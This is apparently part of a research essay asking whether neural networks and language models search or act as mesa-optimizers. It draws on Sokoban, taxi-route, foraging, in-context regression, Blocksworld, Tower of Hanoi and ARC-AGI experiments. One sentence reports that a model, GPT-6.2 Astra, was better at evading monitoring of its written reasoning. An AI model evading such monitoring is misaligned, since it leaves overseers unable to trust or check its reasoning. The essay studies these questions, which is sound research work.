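More time does not help a system that only looks up a stored answer, so these results are strong evidence that the network works on the level it is given. In Millidge's terms, it is at least partly a direct optimizer. The results do not show that it compares plans, because the pencil method for mazes also gets further with more rounds of shading and never compares two routes. If the network explored continuations as A* does, one might expect it to need more time on levels where A* has to examine more positions.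 Taufeeque and colleagues found no such relation, though the network could still be searching with different heuristics. When they looked inside the network, they found a plan but no sign of a procedure for scoring rival plans, though they had low confidence in this conclusion.

### Larger levels and long corridors

The original network could only accept ten-by-ten levels because its final stage had a fixed size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with a simpler one that works at any size and left the rest unchanged. They then tested the modified network on a separate collection of levels, some with more than four boxes.

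| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 | 45 per cent |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19 per cent |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13 per cent |

The largest levels that the network solved had three to four times the area of a training level. Neither a table of memorised levels nor a method that depended on the exact grid size could have solved them. But the network failed most of the large levels, and the reason is uncertain. It solved less than half of the levels even within the original size limits, so the new collection must have been difficult in other ways, or the substitute final stage must have lost information, or both.

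In a simpler test of path length alone, the researchers built square levels with a long zig-zag path and no real puzzle. The network solved all of them up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, no matter how long it was given to compute. A lack of time can't explain this, and the levels have no wrong turns that would mislead a rule of thumb. The most likely explanation is that the network's method, whatever it is, has a limited range. A search that could only follow a path for a certain distance would fail in this way, but a method that passed information from square to square without comparing anything would also fail if the signal faded along the way.

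The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained to find paths had a similarly abrupt limit, slightly beyond the look-aheads in their training.

### Taxi routes with detours

A system can also fail on a long route because its internal map is wrong. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. One dataset contained the shortest possible routes, another contained noisy versions of the shortest routes, and the third contained random walks. The transformers saw only the routes, so they could learn about the streets only from those routes.

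The researchers reconstructed the street map that each transformer's predictions implied, and found that it bore little resemblance to Manhattan. When they introduced detours, the transformers' route planning broke down. The researchers attributed this failure to the incoherent maps.

One of their measures of a map uses the fact that a driver's possible next moves depend on where the driver is, not on how they got there. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, a transformer with a coherent map should treat the same continuations as possible after both. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses the same benchmark for newer models, describes how to score this. The program generates continuations after one route and counts how many of them have a probability above 1 per cent after the other.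 If eight out of ten do, the score is 0.8. Other measures check that the transformer distinguishes between routes that end at different junctions. The real map would score 1 on all these measures.

A transformer could do badly after a detour for several reasons. It may have learned common sequences of turns, like the commuter. It may plan on a map with streets that don't exist. Or it may have a roughly correct map but lose track of its position, because training only on shortest routes gives it no examples of a driver turning away from the destination. A low score on the measure based on two routes to one junction means that the transformer's representation of its position, or of the moves available there, depends on how it got there, which would be enough to spoil any plan.

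A transformer may also make turns that make its map look wrong, even if the map is sound, because it cannot plan far enough ahead. Vafa and colleagues had tested journeys whose shortest route was up to 100 steps long. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) limited this to 50, so that the test would not require longer planning than the training did. It trained its own transformers on random journeys, which are rarely the shortest and so give little practice in finding shortest routes. Adding layers improved these models substantially, while making each layer wider hardly helped. That would make sense if the task takes several steps of computation in a row, but deeper networks may also just learn better maps.

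Varying the distance to the destination after the detour could separate these explanations. If the transformer fails when it is only five junctions away, its horizon is unlikely to be the problem. If it recovers from detours near the destination and fails only on long journeys, a faulty map is a less plausible explanation, although map errors also cause more failures on longer routes.

Passing the detour test would not show that a transformer searches. A detour puts the driver at a different junction but leaves the streets unchanged, so a driver with a table of the best route from every junction to every other could recover from any detour without searching. Closing roads is a harder test for a driver who relies on such a table. The transformers that Vafa and colleagues tested broke down under detours, which shows that they had not learned even what the table contains.

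### Foraging in new arenas

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) gave a recurrent network a task closer to an animal's life. In their game, ForageWorld, an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in a 96-by-96-square arena. It sees only a 9-by-11 window at a time, about 1 per cent of the arena. Food runs out where the agent eats it, then returns later. At each step the agent earns a reward of 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.3 if one of them is below half.

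The researchers froze the trained agent's weights and put it in arenas it had not seen before. It first explored in widening loops around its starting point, much as ants and bees do. Later it returned directly to food patches it had found, even though they were far outside the area it could see. Its internal activity must have held some record of their locations, because the program never gave it a list. A network trained without memory did much worse.

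The agent was also selective about where it returned. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a statistical model to predict, 50 steps before the agent ate, which patch it would choose, based on what had happened at each one. The agent favoured patches where it had eaten less and avoided those where it had met more predators, but did not favour patches near water. The statistical model describes these choices, not the process that produced them. The researchers call the behaviour planning-like, and it does look as if the agent weighs up its options. But the agent might instead have a preference for each remembered patch that weakens whenever it eats or meets a predator there, and go to the patch it prefers most. To return in a straight line, it needs a direction and a distance, but does not need to compare routes.

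The agent's ability to keep track of where it is may also come partly from how the researchers trained it. In some experiments, they gave it a second training objective, to report its position relative to where it started. Agents without this extra training did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. The training makes it less surprising that an agent can find its way back to a patch.

The arenas were new, but the program that generated them had also generated the training arenas, so these tests stayed within the training distribution. An experimenter could go beyond it by adapting one of Tolman's designs. After the agent had found several patches, the experimenter could build a long wall across the direct route to one of them, in a game where such walls had never appeared, and let the agent see the whole wall before it became hungry. An agent that merely heads for the remembered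 place would walk up to the wall and then have to follow it to find a way round. An agent that plans with an up-to-date map should set off towards the nearer end of the wall, or choose another patch if the way round is too long.

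## Whether transformers fit a model to the examples they are shown

The agents in mazes and games might have searched for routes or moves, while a transformer might search for a rule that explains the examples in its prompt. If a prompt reads "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a language model will usually answer "maison", although nobody has asked for a translation and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The examples may only indicate which familiar task to perform, or the transformer may fit a small model to them as it processes the prompt. In the second case, the candidate solutions are the possible settings of that small model.

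Researchers mostly study this question with numerical examples, because they can calculate the best possible answer. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) uses prompts that list inputs with their outputs under some function, followed by a new input, called the query. The transformer must predict the query's output. Each prompt uses a different function, so the transformer has to work out the function from the examples. For linear functions, researchers usually compare the transformer's predictions with those of *least squares*, which picks the linear function with the smallest sum of squared errors on the examples.

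### One step in one layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that transformers solve such problems by running gradient descent during a single pass. This is separate from the gradient descent that trained the transformer. It adjusts a small model that exists only in the network's internal activity while it processes one prompt. If each input is a single number, the small model is y = w × x, and one step works like this:

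```
loss:              L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (w × x_i − y_i)²
one step:          w_new = w − (rate/N) × Σ (w × x_i − y_i) × x_i
starting at w = 0: w_new = (rate/N) × Σ y_i × x_i
prediction:        w_new × x_query = (rate/N) × Σ y_i × x_i × x_query
```

N is the number of examples, and the rate sets the size of the step. An attention layer can compute the last line. Attention multiplies a number derived from the query (x_query) by one derived from each example (x_i), multiplies the product by a third number (y_i), and adds up the results across examples. The layer's weights can supply the constant factor rate/N.

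This is exact only for linear attention, which uses the products as they are. Standard transformers first apply the softmax function, which turns the products into positive shares that add up to one.

### Doubling the numbers

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the rate is 0.4. The sum of y_i × x_i is 2 + 8 = 10, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives a slope of 2, so one step predicts 6. Least squares divides the same 10 by the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 = 5, and also gets a slope of 2. The two methods agree on this prompt but can differ when it is rescaled.

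| Prompt | One step | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4), query 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Outputs doubled: (1, 4), (2, 8), query 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Everything doubled: (2, 4), (4, 8), query 6 | 48 | 12 |
| Everything halved: (0.5, 1), (1, 2), query 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |

One step of gradient descent multiplies by a fixed rate, whereas least squares divides by the average squared input. A rate of 0.4 therefore gives the correct slope of 2 only if the squared inputs average 2.5. If the inputs double, that average becomes 10 and the first step gives a slope of 8, which is four times too large. Further steps at the same rate increase the error, taking the slope to −16 and then to 56. If the inputs are halved instead, the first step gives too small a slope, and further steps gradually raise it towards 2.

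An experimenter therefore has to change the size of the inputs to find out which method a network uses. Tests that keep the inputs at the size used in training can't show this, even if they change the outputs.

### Failing in the same way

von Oswald and colleagues ran this test on a single layer of linear attention. Each prompt had ten examples with ten input numbers each, all between −1 and 1, and every training prompt used a new linear function. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, using the rate that worked best on 10,000 tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, the two made almost identical predictions.

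The researchers then widened or narrowed the range of the inputs. Outside the trained range, the layer's error rose quickly, and the error of gradient descent rose by the same amount. This shared failure is better evidence that the layer performs gradient descent than success would have been, because a layer that computed least squares would have stayed accurate, and one that had learned an unrelated shortcut would probably have failed differently. The trained weights also matched the weights the researchers had derived by hand, apart from a scaling factor.

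Deeper networks fit the hypothesis less closely. Networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step so that later steps make faster progress. For the five-layer network, the researchers had to tune ten extra numbers to get this match. The agreement was worse with softmax attention.

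A competing account is that transformers use a faster method than gradient descent, as the title of *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) indicates. Gradient descent typically removes a fixed share of the remaining error at each step, whereas a second-order method can square the error. An error of one half becomes 1/64 after five halvings, but about one four-billionth after five squarings. A network's accuracy at each depth can therefore help distinguish the two methods.

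### Fitting the wrong pairs

In these experiments, researchers trained transformers specifically to learn from lists of examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained them only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. In the simplest case, each item was a list of numbers, and a fixed rule turned each item into the next. The rule differed between sequences, so a transformer had to estimate it from the items so far to predict well.

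A single layer of linear attention again learned almost exactly one step of gradient descent. As the sequence got longer, the error of a standard seven-layer transformer fell in nearly the same way as the error of seven steps of an improved method. The researchers had tuned this method to be accurate, not to imitate the transformer, so the tuning did not force the match.

They then gave the trained transformers regression prompts, which the models had not seen in training. Every pair of neighbouring items in the training sequences was an example of the rule. A regression prompt alternates inputs and outputs, so each output is also followed by the next example's input, which is unrelated to it. A prompt with ten examples therefore contains ten real pairs and nine false ones.

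The transformers' error rose briefly at first and then fell as they were shown more examples, but it was higher than ordinary least squares would have given. Least squares fitted to all neighbouring pairs, including the false ones, produced a similar error curve, with the same early rise. The transformers had evidently kept their ability to fit a model but applied it to the wrong data. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, because fitting every neighbouring pair was correct in training but not here.

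### How many tasks training needs

If training uses only a few functions, a transformer can memorise them and recognise which one a prompt comes from. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many training functions a transformer needs before it can handle new ones. Each function took eight numbers as input, and each prompt had up to 16 examples with random noise in the outputs. They trained each transformer on a fixed set of up to about a million functions. The standard training run used 128 million prompts regardless of the number of functions.

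They compared the transformers with two ideal methods. The first has a list of the training functions and averages their predictions, giving much more weight to functions that fit the examples well. No method can do better on the training functions. The second, *ridge regression*, is least squares with a slight pull towards zero, and it is the best method for new functions.

Suppose training used only the slopes 1 and 4, and the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors add up to 5 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 4. At the noise level in the experiment, the first method assigns almost all the probability to slope 1, so it predicts 3 for a query of 3. Ridge regression predicts about 5.7, much closer to the correct answer of 6.

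With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the first method and did badly on new functions. With more functions, they behaved more like ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, more training on the same functions made the transformers more like the first method. Above it, more training made them more like ridge regression, which is surprising because the first method would still have scored better in training. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled the threshold. A penalty on large weights lowered it, which fits the argument that pressure for simplicity favours general methods, though the penalty also made the transformers less accurate.

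These results undermine the idea that success on new tasks is a sign of search. Only the first method fails on new functions, although it is closer to a literal search because it evaluates every function on its list. Ridge regression can get its answer from a formula without comparing any functions. However, the comparison with transformers covers only their predictions, so it does not show that a transformer trained on few functions goes through a list.

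### A gap in the training range

The new functions in that experiment came from the same source as the training functions. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of functions out of training. They used linear functions with ten inputs. Each function has ten weights, which can be pictured as an arrow in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on functions whose arrows lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on functions whose arrows pointed in any direction.

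When the training angle was less than about 120 degrees, the transformers did well inside the trained region and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, even on arrows pointing the opposite way. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees.

The training examples covered far more than two thirds of the possible functions, because in ten dimensions most arrows are nearly at right angles to any given direction. Arrows within 120 degrees make up about 94 per cent of the total, and those within 135 degrees more than 99 per cent. The transformers therefore filled in a small gap, but this took more than recognising a near neighbour. With the 120-degree threshold, an arrow in the middle of the gap is about 60 degrees from the closest training example.

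Narrow training also had an advantage. On functions within their training range, transformers trained on angles up to about 90 degrees beat least squares when given only a few examples, because they could rule out functions that never came up in training. Someone who tested only familiar functions would have preferred these specialised transformers.

### Mixtures of lines and waves

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) tested a transformer on kinds of function absent from its training data. The training data was about a billion prompts, half from straight lines and half from waves. The transformer made good predictions for both kinds, so it could distinguish them using the examples in the prompt.

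The researchers then added a line and a wave together. The transformer's predictions were reasonable if one dominated, but if both contributed substantially, they became erratic and didn't even follow the examples in the prompt. The transformer also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, which appeared in only about 100 of the billion training prompts.

A regression can fit curves if earlier layers first turn the input into suitable features, and in 2022 von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers can fit waves this way. A regression with one feature for the line and another for the right wave could also fit their sum by giving each feature its own weight. The erratic predictions are therefore evidence that this transformer did not fit the line and the wave together. It may still have searched, but only among individual lines and individual waves, where it could not have found the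 sum.

### Accuracy to many decimal places

Two methods whose results look the same on a graph may differ in the eighth decimal place. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) gave standard softmax transformers problems with 20 equations, five unknowns and no noise. On such problems, gradient descent can keep improving until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic. The transformers' average squared error stopped improving at about 10^-8, roughly a million times worse than that limit, and going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference.

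The researchers also made the outputs ten times larger without changing the range of the inputs, and a 12-layer transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 100 million. As the table of rescaled prompts shows, least squares and gradient descent from zero both scale their predictions in proportion to the outputs, so their errors should grow by a factor of 10 and their squared errors by a factor of 100. The transformer must have been doing something else, which approximated least squares very closely on familiar problems and poorly on others.

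Liu and colleagues attributed part of the problem to multiplication, which a single layer of softmax attention can't do exactly. They built networks that can, and trained them to carry out individual steps of gradient descent. When they ran such a network repeatedly, it reached a squared error of about 10^-13 and lost far less accuracy on unfamiliar outputs. These networks learned from demonstrations of the steps, as did the transformers that learned depth-first search from records of it.

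*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) also studies a trained layer that is applied repeatedly, here to sort inputs into two classes. Normalised gradient descent takes steps of a fixed length, so larger inputs don't produce larger steps. The paper proves that the repeated layer still works on prompts whose inputs are distributed differently from those in training, provided the new distribution belongs to a broad family that includes the bell curve.

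Transformers can also fit a model without iterative steps. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that they can approximate ridge regression and least squares to any desired accuracy. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) give constructions that use linear attention to implement the least-squares formula for a single input number. Division is the difficult part, because linear attention only multiplies and adds. These constructions show what suitable weights could do, not what training produces, but they mean that accurate least-squares predictions don't prove that a transformer is using gradient descent.

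### Language models that learned from text

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested whether a real language model, LLaMA-7B, learns from examples in its prompt by gradient descent. They gave it up to eight examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, either in the prompt or as training data for ordinary gradient descent on its weights. The two methods produced different predictions, and the prompt usually worked better. On the news task, training on eight examples gave 42 per cent accuracy, and reaching 69 per cent took 512 examples.

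The order of the examples also mattered much more in a prompt than in gradient descent. Gradient descent averages over all the examples at each step, so their order makes no difference. Variants that use a few examples at a time depend on the order, but less than the language model did.

These results count against the claim that putting examples in a prompt is equivalent to training the whole model on them. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the network fits a small model inside itself. Shen and colleagues tried training single layers where such a model might be, but couldn't test every possible part of the network. In a language model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so gradient descent spread over several layers would also depend on the order of the examples.

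Shen and colleagues have a better argument against the hand-derived weights. The construction requires more than 99.99 per cent of the numbers in some weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. It also requires the factor rate/N to change with the number of examples in the prompt. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis for models trained on ordinary text.

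### Whether a few steps are a search

von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues class gradient descent as local search, so the label has some justification. But if one counts the candidates that a process evaluates, a single layer hardly searches at all. It starts from a slope of zero and moves to another slope, without calculating how well either fits.

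It is also doubtful that the network represents its objective. The layer computes one formula, which happens to be a gradient step for squared error. Suppose a prompt contains (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 8). A slope of 4 minimises squared error, while a slope of 2 minimises absolute error. A different prompt can change the data, but no prompt can make this layer minimise absolute error. By Wentworth's standard, the layer accepts many problems, but only with squared error as the way of scoring answers.

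Still, squared error correctly predicted how the layer would respond to a wide range of prompts, so it is not an objective invented afterwards, as the bottle cap's was. In Millidge's terms, the layer is a weak kind of direct optimizer, like Gauss-Jordan elimination.

The 2022 construction fails Flint's test of recovery from a push. Each layer adds a correction to a running prediction and then reduces the remaining errors on the examples. With the original prompt and a rate of 0.2, the running prediction is 3 after the first layer, and further layers add 1.5, 0.75 and so on, approaching 6. If someone changes the 3 to a 5, the later layers still add the same amounts, because these depend only on the remaining errors on the examples, so the prediction approaches 8. An ordinary program for gradient descent would recover from a change to its slope, as Flint's square-root program does from a changed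 guess. So a network can reproduce the results of gradient descent without being an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

### Fitting data and pursuing goals

A search for the best regression would compare settings of a small model, scoring them only on examples already in the prompt. Even a thorough search of this kind would not be a search for ways to affect the world. In the map-reader's case, it corresponds to drawing the map, not to choosing a destination or a route. A system could do both, by first estimating how a new city's roads work and then comparing routes on the resulting map, but the regression experiments only concern the first part.

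These results weaken one argument against mesa-optimizers, that a network can't optimize anything within a single pass. Training can produce networks that perform a few steps of optimization in one pass, at least when the networks are small and the tasks are simple. But the concern about mesa-optimizers is mainly about objectives that a system can advance by acting.

One could test for such an objective by letting the predictions affect what happens next. Suppose an app publishes a transformer's forecasts of traffic on the bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the app predicts a jam. A system that pursued accurate forecasts as a goal might choose a forecast that would still be right after drivers reacted to it. One that only fitted past traffic would forecast a jam whenever the examples suggested one, even if the forecast then kept the bridge clear.

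## Language models on unfamiliar problems

A language model can plan in words. If someone asks it how to rearrange some blocks, it may write a plan, point out a mistake in it and write a better one. An agent in a maze has nowhere to write, so any search it does has to happen inside its network. A language model's search may instead happen in the text it writes.

### Three places where search can happen

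In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a hand moves one block at a time and can only pick up a block that has nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, with block B beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, might write something like this:

```
Plan 1:  C to the table, A onto B, B onto C      fails: B is under A
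Plan 2:  B onto C, A onto B                      fails: A is under C
Plan 3:  C to the table, B onto C, A onto B      works
```

This is literal search, because the model proposes three plans, checks each one and keeps the one that works. The two failed plans also rule out every order except the one in Plan 3. Plan 1 shows that B has to go onto C before A goes onto B, and Plan 2 shows that C has to come off A before B goes onto C.

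If the model answers without writing anything first, it must make any comparison of plans inside the network, and a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that build on one another. The answer looks the same whether the network compared plans or recognised the problem, so only a study of its internal activity, like the one that found Claude planning its rhymes, could show such a search directly.

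A search can also take place in the software around a model. Suppose a program generates 20 plans with a model, runs each through a checker and returns one that works. If each plan has a one-in-ten chance of working, independently of the others, the program succeeds 88 per cent of the time. The program does the searching, and the model could be producing plans entirely by rules of thumb.

Such software can make a large difference to a score. In ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles run by the organisation ARC Prize, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In ARC Prize's results for 2025, a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 54 per cent of the puzzles at about $30 each, while the best model on its own, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, solved 37.6 per cent at $2.20 each. The two used different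 models, so refinement may not account for the whole gap. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) studies a mixed arrangement in which the model criticises and revises its own plans, which makes the checker as fallible as the planner.

Whether a written search makes the model a mesa-optimizer depends on whether the learned system is the network alone or also includes the text it reads and writes. The candidate plans are in that text, along with the objective from the prompt, so they are inside the system only if the text counts as part of it. Even then, the objective came from the user and will be different in the next prompt. Hubinger and colleagues worried about objectives that training puts in the system, and a written search for a way to build the tower of blocks a user asked for is not evidence of one.

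### Reasoning that may not decide the answer

The three-block problem is a textbook example, so a model may have seen those two failures many times during training. It could be reciting a search that somebody else did. It could also recognise the solution at once and write out the failed plans only because the reasoning it learned from included such plans.

An experimenter can test this by deleting the note that B is under A, or replacing it with a false one. If the model still gives the same final plan, the note probably didn't determine the answer. If the plan changes, the note affected it. Relying on the text without such a test is risky, and may become riskier. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, according to the model's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

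The length of a model's reasoning can also indicate whether it is searching, because a program that searches Blocksworld by exploring positions takes longer when it has to examine more of them. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that the reasoning of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did not get longer in step with the number of positions. The model could still have been searching with different shortcuts, as with the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied.

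### The same problem under other names

Blocksworld is so common in textbooks and online that a model might solve it by following familiar phrases. Researchers therefore keep the structure of the problem and change its words. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes versions of Blocksworld with misleading names and others with random strings of characters. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists one set of misleading names, in which "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". Plan 3 then looks like this:

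| Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Put down C | Succumb C |
| Pick up B | Attack B |
| Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The two versions are identical to a conventional planning program, because it works from the rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. Renaming "stack" to "overcome" would make no difference.

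Changing the names made a great difference to early language models. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading names and that InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, solved seven. The model in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* was trained on planning problems, but not on the renamed version. It often produced actions from ordinary Blocksworld instead of using the new names, such as putting down an object that didn't exist in the problem.

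*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) changed the rules of tasks as well as the wording. One task was addition in base 9, where 15 + 26 makes 42 instead of 41. GPT-4 and other models could do some of the altered tasks, but consistently did worse on them than on the usual versions. Base-9 addition needs no search, only a general method for carrying digits, so these results show how much the models depended on familiar cases but are little evidence of whether they compared options.

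Reasoning models did much better. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of those with misleading names. The misleading names had been public for some time, so they might have been in its training data. The researchers therefore created a new version that used random strings as names, and the score fell to 37.3 per cent.

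One would expect that drop if o1-preview had seen the older version, but there are other explanations. Random strings are harder to copy correctly than English words, and the researchers had also changed the prompt format. The 97.8 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because the problems had only three to five blocks, and five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways. A table with a plan for every start and every complete goal would need about 250,000 entries, which is small next to the training data of a large language model.

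### Harder problems with random names

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested language models on planning tasks far beyond what such a table could cover. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Sokoban, package delivery and Blocksworld. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, which can be arranged in more than 10^1,000 ways. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings. The results table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved, along with Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program that certainly searches.

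| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6 per cent fewer problems when the names were removed, compared with 26 per cent fewer for GPT-5 and 41 per cent fewer for DeepSeek-R1. This result contradicts the claim that language models only follow the familiar meanings of words, at least for the strongest models.

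The result is weaker evidence of search because Gemini's written reasoning in Blocksworld often uses a well-known recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. The recipe works for any number of blocks without comparing plans. It takes at most four actions per block, or 1,908 for 477 blocks, and Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, however many unnecessary actions it included. Scoring the models by regret, the number of unnecessary actions, could distinguish this recipe from a method that finds short plans.

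The language models did particularly well in domains where the same sequence of actions repeats many times. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, while the planning program Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. This would make sense if Gemini relied mostly on recipes, but there are exceptions. Moving lift passengers seems to suit a simple recipe, yet Gemini solved only 36 of the 45 tasks, while planning programs solved them all.

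Replacing a problem's names with random strings doesn't hide its structure. Gemini's reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight renamed domains, for example by noticing that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. It never named the other four. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recognition, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. This is good evidence against simple recall, although a model can recognise a domain without writing that down.

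Gemini also wrote much more reasoning for the renamed tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Random strings take more tokens to write than ordinary words, which may explain part of the increase. The rest suggests that the model had to work out things it could otherwise have inferred from the names.

### The dispute over larger puzzles

Researchers have disputed how language models perform as puzzles get bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's V3. The researchers made four kinds of puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people who had to cross a river. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large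 puzzles, both fell to zero accuracy, which the researchers describe as a fundamental limitation of both kinds of model.

The puzzle with disks is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Suppose a model knows exactly what to do but gets each move wrong one time in a thousand:

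| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88 per cent |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 per cent |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7 per cent |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

Accuracy can therefore collapse without any change in how the model solves the puzzle. The answer may also be too long for the model's token limit. If each move takes ten tokens, a limit of 65,536 tokens is enough to write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13.

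*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that one of its authors credits largely to Claude Opus, makes the objection about length and says that the models showed some awareness of their own limits. It also objects that the scoring did not allow for impossible puzzles. Under the usual river-crossing rules, for example, a boat for three people can take five couples across but not six, so an experimenter who keeps adding couples will eventually mark a model down for failing an impossible puzzle. The comment recommends checking that every puzzle has a solution and accepting answers in other forms, to separate knowing a method from carrying it out.

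A short program that prints the moves would be one such form, and it would avoid the problem of length. But programming textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi as an exercise for decades, so a model that produced the program would show that it had learned the method, which it may well have memorized.

The comment is right that these results don't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning. They are also weak evidence about whether the models search. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved without search by moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction, and making the only other legal move in between. A model that solved 15 disks perfectly might just be following this rule. Failure on large puzzles is also compatible with search, because the computation required grows quickly. Scorpion Maidu, which does search, failed 126 of the 360 tasks in the comparison with language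 models.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize built its ARC-AGI-3 test from new problems, unlike Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, which are old problems even when renamed or enlarged. The player gets a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to find out by playing what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games are meant to isolate abstract reasoning, and that people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so finding a solution by chance after a thousand tries earns little.

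When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37 per cent, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. After ARC Prize revised the scores in April, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another. By November, ARC Prize's leaderboard showed 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The conditions aren't listed, but the leaderboard's 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 fits only those that produced the higher score in September.

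The two conditions differ in their *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and the rest of its reasoning is lost by the next request. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense it when it gets too long.

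ARC Prize ran Astra with different amounts of reasoning on both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| Extra high | 59.3 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| High | 54.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
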